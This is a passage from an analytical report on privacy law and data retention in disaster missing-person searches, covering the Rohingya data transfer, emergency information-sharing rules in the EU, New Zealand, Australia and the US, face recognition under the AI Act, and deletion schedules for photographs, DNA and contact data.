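States sometimes ask aid workers for data they have gathered. The ICRC reported in 2024 that national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies had received requests for personal data for purposes that conflicted with their humanitarian work. A state can also turn its own search to other purposes. Israel used a hostage search to look for militants, and Ukraine used Clearview on suspected collaborators as well as missing children. Refugees are in the most danger when the data reaches the government they fled.

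More than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled to Bangladesh after Myanmar's army attacked their villages in August 2017. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the Bangladeshi government registered them and gave them cards they needed to receive aid. Human Rights Watch reported in June 2021 that Bangladesh had sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide whom it would allow to return. Myanmar had agreed to take back about 42,000 people.

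Human Rights Watch and UNHCR disagree about whether refugees consented to UNHCR sharing their data with Myanmar. Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees about their registration, and all but one said UNHCR staff had not told them their data would go there. UNHCR replied that its staff had explained this, asked for permission separately, and told people they would get the same help if they refused. Twenty-four interviews are too few to establish what staff told hundreds of thousands of people. But refugees who believe their food depends on a card can't easily refuse a request on the form for that card, even when staff ask properly.

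Both the transfer and some harm from it are documented. Refugees whom Myanmar had cleared for return told Human Rights Watch that they had hidden in other camps because they feared being sent back. Human Rights Watch did not report that Bangladesh had forced any of them to return. The longer-term fear is that Myanmar's army, which took full power in a coup in February 2021, now has a list of people it drove out, and nobody in Bangladesh or at the UN can make it delete the list.

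## What does the law allow during an emergency?

A missing person who can't be reached can't consent to the sharing of their records, and the person looking for them can't consent on their behalf, because they may be hiding from that person. An airline, hospital or ministry with a useful record therefore needs another legal ground for sharing it.

Staff who aren't sure they have a legal basis for sharing personal data may refuse to share it. Bombs in Bali killed about 202 people in October 2002, many of them Australians, and Australia's foreign ministry drew up lists of the dead, injured and missing. According to Reidenberg and colleagues, the Australian Red Cross later told a Senate committee that the Privacy Act had kept it from seeing those lists. The Red Cross compiled its own list from advertisements, news reports and word of mouth, and injured survivors had to repeat their stories to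 one agency after another. After the 2004 tsunami, Australian airlines could not tell the ministry whether the people it was looking for had boarded a plane.

Canada's prime minister and foreign ministry also cited privacy law when they refused to name 146 Canadians who were missing or dead after the tsunami. The country's privacy commissioner replied that the law already allowed disclosure in the public interest, so Canada, unlike Australia, needed guidance on its existing law rather than a new one.

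### Vital interests in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires a legal ground for every use of personal data. One ground is consent, and another is that the use is necessary to protect the "vital interests" of the person concerned or of somebody else. No official has to declare an emergency first. Each organisation judges for itself whether the vital interests ground applies, and may later have to defend that judgement to a regulator.

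The GDPR's preamble describes a vital interest as one essential for someone's life, and mentions natural disasters as a situation where vital interests and the public interest may both justify processing personal data. A hospital could rely on vital interests to send an unconscious patient's photograph to the officials coordinating a search. It is less certain that a website could rely on them to keep 40,000 names for months. In 2007 the EU's data protection regulators interpreted similar wording in the older European law narrowly, limiting its use for medical records to life-saving treatment of people who could not express their wishes. Reidenberg and colleagues inferred that vital interests might justify individual actions but not large databases, though they also saw a strong case that survivors have a vital interest in getting news to their relatives.

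This permission lasts as long as the organisation needs the data to protect someone's life, and the rule is stricter for face templates because the GDPR gives biometric data extra protection. For example, a hospital in Italy can use the vital interests rule to make a template of an unconscious woman's face and compare it with missing-person reports only while she is unable to consent. Once she can answer, staff have to ask for her consent, and she may refuse to let them tell her brother. If she dies, the GDPR no longer covers her data, although national law may.

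After someone has been missing for months, it becomes hard to argue that the search is saving a life. Tracing services then usually rely on the public interest, which under the GDPR needs a basis in EU or national law. Germany passed such a law in 2009. According to Weber, Batch and Dwidar's *Restoring Family Links* (2021), an article by Red Cross staff, the law makes finding missing people and reconnecting families official tasks of the German Red Cross and allows the necessary transfers of data abroad. The German Red Cross therefore doesn't have to show in each case that a life is at stake. France's regulator authorised a tracing database for the French Red Cross in 2012.

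A volunteer group has no such law to rely on. It can list names on the basis of its "legitimate interests", provided these outweigh the interests of the people listed, but that basis isn't enough for face templates. Volunteers in Europe are therefore in a weaker legal position when they add a face search to a registry, even if it works better than comparing names.

While the EU was drafting the GDPR, Reidenberg and colleagues suggested that it expressly allow three uses of data after a disaster: identifying the people affected, helping them obtain services, and informing the appropriate people. The final regulation mentions disasters in its preamble, which guides interpretation, but its binding articles contain no separate disaster rule.

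### Live face recognition and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans the police from using live face recognition in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. One covers the search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The conditions are set out in the Act and in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding:

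- The country must have passed its own law allowing this use. Without one, the ban applies in full.
- A court or an independent authority must approve each search beforehand. In an urgent case the police can start first, but must apply within 24 hours.
- The police must be looking for a specific person, in a limited area and for a limited time. The area should not normally be a whole city.
- The police must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, including those of passers-by, and register the system in an EU database. In an urgent case they can register it afterwards.
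- Nobody may take a decision that harms someone on the basis of the software's result alone.

The ban and its exceptions apply only to law enforcement. In some countries, searching for a vulnerable person is an administrative matter unless the police suspect a crime. Under the guidelines, the GDPR governs live face recognition in these administrative searches. This would cover many searches after a flood or an earthquake, but they could still be hard to justify. If a civil protection agency scanned everyone in an evacuation centre to find one lost toddler, it would process the faces of hundreds of adults. The vital interests rule for biometric data wouldn't cover those adults because they could consent, so the agency would probably need a national law or their explicit consent.

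The Commission also notes that adults have a right to disappear, so a report from a worried relative doesn't always justify a police search. A search may be justified if the person left a note suggesting suicide, has a mental illness, or left without any belongings.

Most face searches after disasters so far have compared stored photographs, as Turkey's ministry did with pictures of rescued children, so the ban on live recognition would not have applied to them. Some would be affected by the Act's ban on AI systems that build face databases by copying pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, which has no exception for missing people. A group in the EU could look online for pictures of one named child, but couldn't build a collection like Clearview's to find her.

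In 2026 the EU postponed part of the AI Act. The duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used for biometrics and law enforcement, will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. The bans and their exceptions, which have applied since 2 February 2025, did not change.

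The delay postpones the Act's detailed rules on assessing fundamental rights, but the exception for missing people itself requires such an assessment, and that requirement is already in force. The Commission's guidelines, written when the detailed rules were due to apply from August 2026, told police to follow them in the meantime, and the same reasoning holds for the longer delay. In December 2026, police who want to search a station for a missing child must therefore still do the assessment, although the software's maker doesn't yet have to meet the Act's standards for high-risk systems.

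### New Zealand's emergency codes

An earthquake killed 185 people in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 22 February 2011. The government declared a national emergency the next day. Within 24 hours the privacy commissioner, Marie Shroff, issued a temporary code setting out what information organisations could share. The Privacy Act already had an exception for a "serious and imminent threat" to life or health, but agencies were unsure how far it went and hesitated to rely on it.

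Under the code, any public or private organisation could share information about someone it reasonably believed was involved in the emergency. It had to do so for a purpose directly related to the government's response, such as identifying the missing, arranging medical care or informing families. The information could go to public bodies, to organisations helping to manage the emergency or providing aid, and to people "responsible" for that person. The code did not authorise disclosure to the news media.

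An airline used the code to tell police, relatives and friends whether people had flown into or out of Christchurch. Officials also gave foreign embassies information about students at a language school in the Canterbury Television building, whose collapse caused 115 of the deaths. The code also covered law enforcement related to the emergency, and the corrections department used it to find high-risk offenders on probation who had left their usual addresses. That may have been reasonable, but a survivor who gave an aid agency a new address might not have expected a probation officer to see it.

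The list of responsible people included parents, partners, guardians, adult children and siblings, and anyone the person had named as an emergency contact. Other adult relatives counted only if they lived in the same household. The aunt who searched for Andrés Molina after the Venezuelan earthquakes would have qualified only if she had lived with him or he had named her. A violent husband would also have qualified, but the code allowed disclosure without requiring it, so an organisation that knew of the danger could refuse him.

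The code was due to expire on 24 May 2011, or earlier if the national emergency ended. Shroff soon removed the link to the emergency, because a sudden end could have disrupted work in progress. She later extended the code to 30 June so that agencies could adjust their arrangements. A study she commissioned found that some agencies had relied on the code as their legal authority and that it had reassured them about sharing information.

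Shroff then proposed a permanent version, which the commissioner's office adopted in 2013 and reissued in 2020. It takes effect automatically when the government declares a national emergency and lasts until 20 working days after the emergency ends. Agencies can therefore train staff on it in advance. It doesn't apply to a local emergency, so officials responding to a landslide that buries one village may have to rely on the ordinary exceptions.

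### Australia's disaster law

New Zealand based its code on Part VIA of Australia's Privacy Act, which the Australian parliament added in 2006 after the problems in Bali and the tsunami. The prime minister or the minister responsible for the Act can declare an emergency in Australia or abroad if it affected Australian citizens or permanent residents. The permission begins when the declaration is signed. It ends on the date in the declaration, when the government revokes the declaration, or after 12 months, whichever comes first.

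Besides lifting the ordinary privacy rules, Part VIA protects anyone who shares information as it allows from being sued for breaking a duty of confidence. It also overrides most secrecy laws, though not those protecting the intelligence services. This matters to an airline or a doctor, who may worry about a lawsuit as well as the privacy regulator.

Australia's Part VIA originally gave government agencies more freedom than companies. An airline could tell the foreign ministry that a passenger had boarded, and the ministry could tell his mother. Unlike New Zealand's code, Part VIA did not let the airline tell her directly. The Australian rule was slower for families, but the officials who spoke to them were more likely to have complete information. Since amendments in December 2024, each declaration has had to specify the kinds of information it covers, who may share and receive it, and for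 what purposes.

In 2014, Australia's privacy commissioner made a rule for cases where people go missing outside a disaster. It recognises the Australian Red Cross, along with police missing persons units, as a body that locates missing people. The rule lets organisations give the Red Cross information about a missing person who can't consent. Weber and colleagues present it as an example for other countries.

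### What American law permits

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Apart from the emergency rule for phone companies, the federal laws that matter most in a search are the Privacy Act of 1974, which covers federal agencies, and the health privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which cover most hospitals and health insurers.

A federal agency can disclose a record without consent in "compelling circumstances" affecting someone's health or safety, but it must send a notice to the person's last known address, which may be flooded after a hurricane. The more practical route is a "routine use", a type of disclosure that the agency normally has to announce at least 30 days before it begins, so an agency can't create one in time for a disaster that has already happened.

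The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) activates its family registry after the president declares a disaster. Displaced adults can register and choose which relatives and friends may see their entry. The registry's "routine uses" under the Privacy Act let FEMA share records with recognised voluntary organisations that reunite families, and with American and foreign agencies looking for missing people. They also let FEMA give records to law enforcement agencies prosecuting violations of law, which survivors might not expect.

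Reidenberg and colleagues proposed that every federal agency with useful records should adopt a similar routine use before the next disaster. After a disaster declared by the president, or a comparable one abroad, their draft would let agencies share records with disaster officials and recognised aid or tracing organisations. They also suggested that Congress could amend the Privacy Act to allow such disclosures from all federal records. The draft's weak point is the term "duly recognized", which leaves unclear who would recognise a foreign organisation and how quickly.

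Hospitals have more freedom, even without a declared emergency. HIPAA lets them share a patient's location, general condition or death with organisations authorised by law or by their charters to assist in disaster relief, so that the family can be told. Patients who are able to decide should have a chance to object, unless the hospital judges that asking would interfere with the emergency response.

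The government can relax the rules further for a short time, as it did after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. If the president has declared a disaster and the health secretary has declared a public health emergency, the secretary can waive the penalties for breaking certain HIPAA rules, including the one that lets patients keep their names out of the hospital's directory. A hospital could then list a woman who had asked to be left out because she was hiding from her husband, and face no federal penalty. The waiver applies only in the declared disaster area and lasts up to 72 hours after the hospital activates its disaster plan.

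| Rule | What starts the permission | Who may receive the data | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, vital interests | A threat to someone's life | Anyone who needs it to protect that person | The threat ends or, for face templates, the person can consent |
| EU AI Act, missing people | A national law and approval of the search | Police | The time limit for the search |
| New Zealand, standing code | A declared national emergency | Public bodies, responders, aid providers and close relatives | 20 working days after the emergency |
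| Australia, Part VIA | A declaration by the prime minister or minister | Those specified in the declaration | Its end date, revocation or 12 months |
| US Privacy Act, routine use | A notice published in advance | Those listed in the notice | No fixed end |
| HIPAA, disaster relief | The hospital's own decision | Relief organisations and, through them, families | No fixed end |
| HIPAA waiver | Declarations by the president and health secretary | Relatives and friends | 72 hours after the hospital's disaster plan starts |

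Rules that depend on a declared emergency are easier to apply, because a clerk on a night shift can check whether the government has made a declaration but can't easily judge whether the GDPR's vital interests rule covers a list of 300 evacuees. The GDPR, however, also works in small disasters and in the hours before any minister has acted. Regulators could combine these advantages by publishing guidance in advance on how the ordinary law applies in a disaster. At their 2011 meeting in Mexico City, the world's privacy commissioners adopted a resolution, suggested by New Zealand, that called for reviews of the law.

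Reidenberg and colleagues recommended that such guidance also cover distant disasters that affect a country's citizens or their relatives. Spain would have been a good candidate for this after the Venezuelan earthquakes, when people in Madrid were reporting relatives missing in La Guaira.

### Volunteers and foreign companies

Federal privacy law doesn't require most volunteers in the United States to get permission to run a registry or to protect the data in it. Neither the Privacy Act nor HIPAA generally covers individuals or non-profits outside health care. These laws probably didn't apply to Elías Haig, the student who briefly ran a Venezuelan registry from the United States. If a hospital gives a patient's details to a relief organisation that HIPAA doesn't cover, HIPAA no longer restricts how the organisation uses them.

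Some state laws are stricter. Illinois requires private organisations and individuals to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face, and its law has no exception for disaster searches. A volunteer face search that is lawful under federal rules could still lead to a lawsuit in Illinois.

Volunteers may be free to collect data even when hospitals can't legally give them any. HIPAA's disaster clause covers organisations authorised by law or charter to assist in relief, so it doesn't cover a website that volunteers have just built. New Zealand's broader code covers organisations "assisting" in managing an emergency, and a volunteer registry working with the authorities might qualify. But the code lists who may receive the data, and it doesn't clearly authorise hospitals to post patients' names on a public website.

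In Europe, volunteers who run a registry have the same basic duties as a company. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, such as keeping a list of relatives to contact. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing other people's details on an open website did not qualify for the equivalent exemption in the earlier law.

The GDPR applies to a company or volunteer group based outside the EU mainly if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. If the woman in Madrid who posted photographs of her missing uncle and aunt had used a registry run from Houston but aimed partly at people in Spain, the GDPR could have protected her phone number. It probably wouldn't have protected the photographs, because her relatives were in Venezuela.

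### The law behind the 2026 registries

Nepal's main privacy statute, the Individual Privacy Act of 2018, generally allows only officials with legal authority and people they permit to collect personal information. Nepal has no equivalent of New Zealand's emergency code. The legality of the FaceTagr search therefore depended largely on whether the authorities had permitted it. Relatives gave the group their own details willingly, but the missing people in the photographs could not consent, and the group also searched pictures from social media.

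American federal law placed few limits on the volunteer organiser, Samir Panthi, who was based in Houston. In India, where his partners had developed the software, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 expressly allows using data without consent to help people during a disaster. Rules issued in November 2025 set May 2027 as the start date for most of the act's duties. During the search, the clearest limit on the group's use of the data was probably its own promise to delete it.

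Venezuela has long had no general data protection law. Its constitution protects private life and gives people the right to see data held about them and learn how it is used. They can also ask a court to correct or destroy data that is wrong or unlawfully affects their rights. In 2011 the Supreme Tribunal added general principles, including consent and purpose limitation. These rules don't make clear whether a nurse in Caracas may send a list of patients to a volunteer website. The constitution also allows the president to declare a "state of alarm" after a catastrophe for 30 days, extendable once by another 30, but the declaration doesn't in itself create rules for sharing data with families.

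Colombian law may have mattered more to the best-known registry, because Jorge Bastidas was in Bogotá when he built it. Colombia's 2012 data protection law covers data processed in the country and normally requires the person's prior authorisation. It makes an exception for medical emergencies, but treats biometric data as sensitive. When a person can't consent, the law allows sensitive data to be used to protect their vital interests, but their legal representative has to authorise it. If Bastidas ran the face search from Bogotá, the law, read strictly, would have required someone with legal authority to approve it for each missing adult. Most people who upload a photograph of a missing cousin or neighbour don't have that authority.

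People who reported relatives through the government's app, VenApp, could rely only on the constitutional rights. They had no independent data protection regulator to ask whether the army could see their reports, and families who feared the government were unlikely to sue it.

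## What should be deleted when the emergency ends, and what must be kept?

When an emergency permission lapses, an organisation may have to stop sharing data under it, but the files it has already gathered stay on its servers. Families still need some of these files, because a search can last for decades and its outcome may depend on a detail recorded in the first week. But as long as a file exists, hackers can steal it and officials can find new uses for it. When the ICRC (2019) published its rules on biometric data, it explained that keeping such data makes people permanently identifiable, which they may not want.

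The longer a registry keeps a person's record, the more likely it is that a break-in will expose it. If a registry had a 2% chance of a serious break-in each year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%, over ten years and 45% over thirty. A family still waiting for news may think that risk worth taking, but someone who came home in the first week runs the same risk for almost no benefit.

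Deleting closed cases can therefore protect many people with little downside. Desaparecidos Terremoto Venezuela had received 82,610 reports by October 2026, of which 29,486 were still open. Deleting the other 53,124, after copying any useful details from the duplicates, would remove 64% of the reports a hacker could steal without affecting an open search. Deleting closed cases would help much less in Nepal, where authorities had identified only 125 of the 4,027 dead by 6 December 2026 and about 3,900 cases were still open.

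### When is an emergency over?

A government can end an emergency by decree, which sets one date for everyone, but the search for missing people may continue past it. On 3 December 2026 Nepal declared 3,915 missing people dead. Such a declaration can help a widow claim an inheritance, but it doesn't identify her husband's grave. Three days later, soldiers exhumed the first ten bodies that laboratories had identified by DNA. If officials had treated the declaration as the end of the emergency and deleted the missing-person files, they would not have known which families to call.

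It is better to switch off phone tracking when the rescue ends and to close a public list when normal communications return. Officials should keep the private file on a missing person until that person's case closes. ABC News described Durba Nada Das, who received the body of his two-year-old son on 6 December while his wife was still missing. Eight-year-old Sultan Tamang's remains were returned the same day, but his mother and four other relatives were still missing, according to *Grieving Nepal families receive first flood victims after DNA tests* (2026) in The New Indian Express. If officials closed a family's file at the first identification, they would delete information they need to find the others.

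### Expiry dates in Google Person Finder

In October 2010 Google told its partners that it would switch off its first Person Finder registries, for Haiti, Chile, China and Pakistan, and send visitors to the Red Cross instead. Google (2010) planned to keep the records in a secure archive for one year while it looked for a permanent owner, and to delete them if it found none. People who had entered a relative's name after the Haiti earthquake had not necessarily agreed to either outcome.

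Deborah, a programmer who replied to the notice on Google's mailing list, accepted the privacy reasons for closing the sites but asked for a test version filled with sample data. Such a version would let developers prepare for the next disaster without keeping real people's records from the last one.

Yee's format for exchanging records, PFIF, gained expiry dates on 7 March 2011, four days before the Japanese earthquake. Google's *パーソンファインダー、東日本大震災での進化（3）* (2012), the company's own account of the Japanese search, says that an entry with no chosen expiry date disappeared from the database after 60 days. The registry grew to about 670,000 records. Police kept sending updates until 16 October, and Google closed the service at the end of the month.

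According to Google's help page, anyone who creates a record must set an expiry date, and any user can extend it or ask for the record's deletion. This suits people who are safe, because their details disappear even if nobody remembers to delete them. But when a whole household has died, nobody may be left to extend its members' entries, so they could vanish before those of people with many living relatives. An operator could prevent this by checking expired entries against the official list of the missing before deleting them.

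Google now says it takes down its whole missing-person registry several months after a crisis and deletes the data. Reidenberg and colleagues found in 2013 that the ICRC took down its online lists once normal communications had resumed but kept the data in its archives for research. MISSING.NET, a French-run registry that let people create profiles before a disaster, had no set procedure for deleting records.

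### Limits on biometric data and DNA

The *Policy on the Processing of Biometric Data by the ICRC* (ICRC, 2019) sets rules for how long staff may keep face images, fingerprints and DNA. Staff must link each retention period to the purpose for which they collected the data. When the period ends, they must delete the data or, if they still need it for that purpose or a compatible humanitarian one, renew the period. They may archive biometric data only if the people concerned have consented and an agreement in which the ICRC acts as a neutral intermediary provides for it.

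The ICRC's policy doesn't limit retention to a set number of years, which is sensible for an organisation that handles both two-week separations and forty-year disappearances. Its weakness is that staff can keep renewing the retention period. Requiring a written reason for each renewal would make it harder to keep data simply out of habit. People can also ask the ICRC to delete their data, and staff should answer within two weeks, or four at most.

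I-Familia, an Interpol database, compares DNA from relatives of missing people with DNA from unidentified remains. It keeps relatives' DNA for five years and DNA from remains for 15 years, according to a presentation on the system (Laurent, 2022). The database holds no names, only biological relationships, dates and DNA profiles, and only Interpol's DNA unit can use it. Relatives' DNA is important because investigators have the missing person's own DNA in only 30% of international requests. In the others, the case may be too old, for example, or nobody may have kept a toothbrush or a medical sample.

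The difference between the two periods can prevent an identification. Suppose a mother gives a sample in 2026 and a fisherman finds her son's bones in 2033. If nobody has renewed her entry, it will have expired in 2031, and she may no longer be alive to give another sample. The shorter period protects living people, who have more to lose from a leak, but relatives need a reminder to renew well before it ends.

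Even a 15-year retention limit can be too short. Angelique Hendrix disappeared from the Dutch town of Stein in 1990, and the Belgian authorities found unidentified remains just across the border a year later. Interpol's I-Familia database matched the remains to her 33 years after they were found, according to Barlaman Today's *INTERPOL's I-Familia database identifies remains of Dutch national Angelique Hendrix* (2024). The match had to wait until a change in Belgian law let the authorities share DNA profiles with Interpol. It was possible only because Belgium still had the remains or a sample from them. A 15-year limit starting at the discovery would have ended in 2006.

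### The numbered graves in Nepal

Nepal's authorities had to bury most of the bodies recovered after the flood before they could identify them. They numbered each of the 335 graves near Devghat, following ICRC guidelines, so that they could exhume a body after a DNA match. At Gokarna, outside Kathmandu, they buried 281 bodies or body parts in numbered graves behind barbed wire, where soldiers stand guard.

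A grave number is useful only when it is connected to other records. It leads to the file on the body, which leads to a DNA profile from the remains. That profile may match one from a relative, whose file contains a phone number. Deleting or losing any one of these records may make the others useless. A little over three months after the flood, officials identified 13 people by DNA but could not reach the relatives of three of them, despite repeated attempts, so those three bodies stayed in the ground.

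Many of the links will have to be kept much longer. Searchers initially recovered about 1,400 bodies and body parts. Even if each came from a different victim, they had still found no remains of more than 2,600 of the 4,027 dead. Relatives' DNA can help identify those victims only if someone, such as a farmer or a construction crew, finds remains later.

### FaceTagr's two promises

The same article by Baral reports two promises that FaceTagr's team made about its data in September 2026. Sushil Singh, the technical coordinator in Nepal, said the team permanently deletes the information once officials have confirmed an identification. Samir Panthi said the team would give the government all identification reports and supporting documents collected through its website.

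The team can keep both its promise to delete its data and its promise to give files to the police, but together they protect families less than the promise to delete suggests. If the team gives the police a file and then deletes its own copy, the state still has the family's data, which may include the seeker's own details, and the team's promise does not bind the police. If the team deletes the file before handing it over, the police never get the record of how the software found the match, which they would need if a family had received the wrong body.

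Most of the registered people have neither a confirmation nor a deletion date, so nothing would trigger the deletion of their entries. About 500 people were on the system in September. Even if they included all 125 people whom Nepal had identified by December, about 375 entries would remain. The declaration of 3 December adds to the confusion, because a volunteer could mistake an official declaration of death for an official identification and delete a file that the laboratory still needs.

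Panthi argued that the privacy risk was limited because the system covers only a relatively small group of missing people, bodies and families. The small group also makes it easier to consult families, since a five-minute call about each of the 500 entries would take about 42 hours in total. The caller could ask whether the family wants the file given to the police, kept by the team for another year, or deleted. After a confirmed identification, the team could give the police only the picture, the body's number and the evidence for the match, get a receipt, and then delete everything else.

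### How long should each kind of data last?

No single rule covers all the data in a search. The retention periods marked "proposal" in the table are based on the reasoning below it, not on an existing standard.

| Data | After the case closes | While the case is open | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone location | Delete within 30 days | Keep only the last position before the phone went silent | Proposal |
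| Photographs of living people | Delete after 90 days, or a year for a child | Keep offline and review every year | ICRC rule that purpose sets the period; lengths are a proposal |
| Face templates | Delete at once | Delete when regular face searches stop | Proposal |
| Contact details | Delete after 90 days | Keep offline and check every year | Proposal |
| Records of the dead | Keep for ten years after the family receives the remains | Keep with no end date | Proposal, longer than Interpol's 15 years for DNA |
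| Relatives' DNA | Delete unless the family wants news of further remains | Five years, renewable with consent | Interpol's period; the consent step is a proposal |
| Audit logs | Two years, then remove names | Two years, then remove names | Proposal |

Phone location data should be deleted quickly. It loses most of its use within days, as batteries die, and a person's movements reveal a great deal about them. The exception is the last position of someone still missing, which may show where to dig or which stretch of river to search. Searchers should ask the phone operator for that position early, since the operator may delete its records on its own schedule. If a detector on a helicopter picks up other people's phones, the crew has no reason to keep those records after the flight.

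Hospitals should keep patients' photographs long enough for someone to notice a mistaken reunion. Ninety days should be enough for adults, who can usually report a mistake themselves. Small children can't, so hospitals should keep their photographs for a year, and the name of the adult who took each child home until the child grows up. Somebody is still looking for each unidentified patient, so hospitals should keep those photographs until staff learn who the patients are.

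Face templates are the easiest data to give up, because software can compute them again from a photograph and newer programs usually need their own templates. Keeping them mainly saves computing time, while a thief could use them to search for the same faces elsewhere. The ICRC puts face images in its highest risk group because they are easy to compare with other collections. Templates of strangers from social media should be deleted as soon as the search that used them ends.

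Contact details should be the first information removed from the public page. After the 2010 earthquake in Chile, one Person Finder user asked how to remove her own details now that she had found the person she was looking for, according to Search Engine Roundtable. A telephone number is essential while a case is open, as the three families in Nepal who could not be reached show, but only the staff handling the case need to see it.

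The case for keeping records is strongest for the unidentified dead. A buried body without a file is very hard to identify, and the dead can no longer be tracked down or arrested. Their relatives can still be hurt, so once families have had a fair chance to look, the police should take photographs of bodies off the public internet and show them only on request. Files on identified bodies should also be kept for some years, because mistakes can surface late. The Spanish soldiers' families learned of the mix-up only after the funerals.

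It is harder to decide when to delete relatives' DNA. It can expose a family secret, and police may want it for criminal cases. But many of the remains recovered in Nepal were only parts of bodies, so one victim may lie in several graves. If a laboratory deletes a family's profile after the first match, later fragments of the same person may remain unidentified. Some families will want to know about every fragment and others will not want to hear again, so staff should ask them.

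The laboratory also has to decide whether to keep the blood or saliva sample, which contains the relative's whole genome. Destroying it after the test removes the most revealing material, but keeping it would allow a better test on badly damaged bones even after the relative has died. The relative should make that choice when giving the sample.

An audit log records who looked at which file. It helps catch a policeman searching for his former wife, but it also shows who is looking for whom. The log has to be kept for longer than an intruder can go undetected, which was ten weeks in the ICRC breach. For comparison, Google removes part of the IP address from advertising data in its server logs after nine months and cookie information after 18. Keeping the log for two years leaves time for a slow complaint or investigation.

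### A child found after ten years

Suppose a two-year-old girl survives a flood in 2026 and a couple takes her in without telling anyone. In 2036, when she is 12, a teacher discovers that she has no birth record. Under Person Finder's rules, her public entry would have disappeared long ago. Her face template would be gone too, but it would probably be of little use because young children's faces change so much.

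Her parents' DNA would be the best evidence. Under a fixed five-year limit, it would have been deleted in 2031, so the plan depends on somebody asking them to renew it. I-Familia compares relatives' DNA with that of the dead, so a national laboratory would need to hold the parents' profiles and compare them with the living girl's. The parents' file would also have to be kept even if she were declared dead.

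Then officials have to find the parents. If, to invent another figure, a telephone number had a 10% chance of going out of use each year, only 35% of numbers would still work after ten years. With two independent numbers, the chance that at least one still worked would be 58%. A yearly message asking whether the details are still correct would do better, because the family could replace one number while the other still worked. It could also ask whether they want the search to go on.

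The plan passes this test if the girl's file keeps a photograph from 2026, a record of any birthmarks, DNA from more than one relative and two current contacts. The file doesn't need the public list or the movements of neighbours who own phones. A children's agency would still have to decide, with the girl, whether and how she meets her parents.

Keeping records until a case closes could hurt a woman who used a flood to leave a violent husband. If nobody finds her, her case stays open and her photograph stays on file for as long as he keeps asking. She needs a way to tell the organisation privately that she is alive. Staff could then close the case, delete her picture and tell him only that they have stopped searching.

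### Copies in other hands

An organisation can delete only the copies it controls. PFIF is designed to send deletions along the same route as the data. When a registry deletes an entry at a user's request, it sets the expiry date to the current time, and other registries that follow the format then delete their copies. But according to Yee, the expiry date is an optional field. If a copy has no expiry date, its deletion depends on the later update, which may never arrive if the original registry has closed.

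Copies made outside the system have no such link. After the Haiti earthquake, Reidenberg and colleagues reported, the US National Library of Medicine used software to copy entries from the ICRC's public website. Taking the ICRC's list offline did not affect the library's copy. After 2010, Google began to require an authorised token for downloads and bound the partners who held one to its expiry dates, so it at least knew whom to ask to delete their copies.

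Volunteers can also keep copies unintentionally. Google's *パーソンファインダー、東日本大震災での進化（2）* (2012) reports that about 5,000 people typed in names from the photographed shelter lists after the Japanese earthquake, and any of them could have saved a list on a home computer. Organisers could ask volunteers to work only in the browser and to confirm at the end that they have kept no copies.

Several groups held data on the same victims in Nepal. FaceTagr's search involved an American company, NowtrKit, and an Indian developer (Macdonald, 2026, *Facetagr offers facial recognition to ID missing Nepal flood victims*), so copies of the data may be in more than one country. Arfath Mohammad, a developer in Hyderabad, ran a separate platform (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Hyderabad techie’s platform helps trace 665 people missing in Nepal floods*). Police published pictures of the dead, and the prime minister's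 office opened a public search for missing and found people.

The front page of that site, the Government of Nepal's *Rasuwa Flood Rescue Portal* (2026), is set to let search engines list it and follow its links, including one to the search for people. Operators can tell search engines to leave out the pages about individuals and ask them to remove old results after the pages close. Neither step affects a company that ignores such settings or a stranger who has saved the picture.

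Some photographs published in an emergency can't be recalled after a few days because others have copied them, so the only effective decision about retention is made before publication. On 28 August, a travel agency posted on Facebook photographs of four missing Singaporeans, taken from scans of their travel documents. Others then made AI images of the four, and one TikTok post with these images had more than 140,000 views by 1 September, according to Sun (2026), in *Nepal floods*.

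### How can anyone prove that data is gone?

It is hard to prove that every copy of a file has been deleted. An undated page of Google's Japanese registry shows a total of about 5,300 records, less than 1% of the 670,000 it held in 2011. This is good evidence that Google removed nearly all of the old entries from public view, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether backups remain.

The ICRC requires outside firms that process biometric data for it to delete the data once it has served its purpose, with a procedure for verifying the deletion. The clause doesn't prescribe a method. A useful procedure would start before the search, with a list of every server, backup and laptop that will hold the data. At the end, the number of records the firm received should equal the total it deleted, handed over and still holds. FaceTagr's team could publish those figures without naming anyone.

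If the registry encrypts each person's file with a separate key, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those on forgotten backup tapes. This doesn't work for copies that someone has exported in readable form. An auditor can look for such exports in the access logs, which is another reason to keep the logs longer than the data.

The registry can also add names and pictures of a few invented people before it shares the data. If one of them later turns up in a vendor's search results or on another website, someone has kept or passed on a copy. If none does, that is weaker evidence that the data was deleted, since someone may have a copy they aren't using.

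Contracts should also forbid vendors from training their software on the photographs. Otherwise, a company could delete every picture of Nepal's dead and still have a face recognition program trained on them, and the effects of that training would be hard to remove.

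## Which safeguards protect people without stopping the search?

A search needs enough data to link two records of the same person, but most people involved can do their work without seeing that data. Limiting who sees the data therefore prevents fewer matches than limiting what searchers can compare.

### Collect less, and ask the sought person first

Registries can protect people by collecting less data, which leaves less to steal. The Family Links Network's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* is a form that Red Cross and Red Crescent staff fill in before they handle tracing data. One of its questions is whether the search needs all the data they plan to collect. A field belongs in a registry if it helps separate the sought person from strangers. Birth year does this well, as the earlier matching example showed, and without it families would have more strangers to rule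 out. Immigration status would rarely settle a match, and a leak could get someone deported, so a registry can leave it out with little harm to the search.

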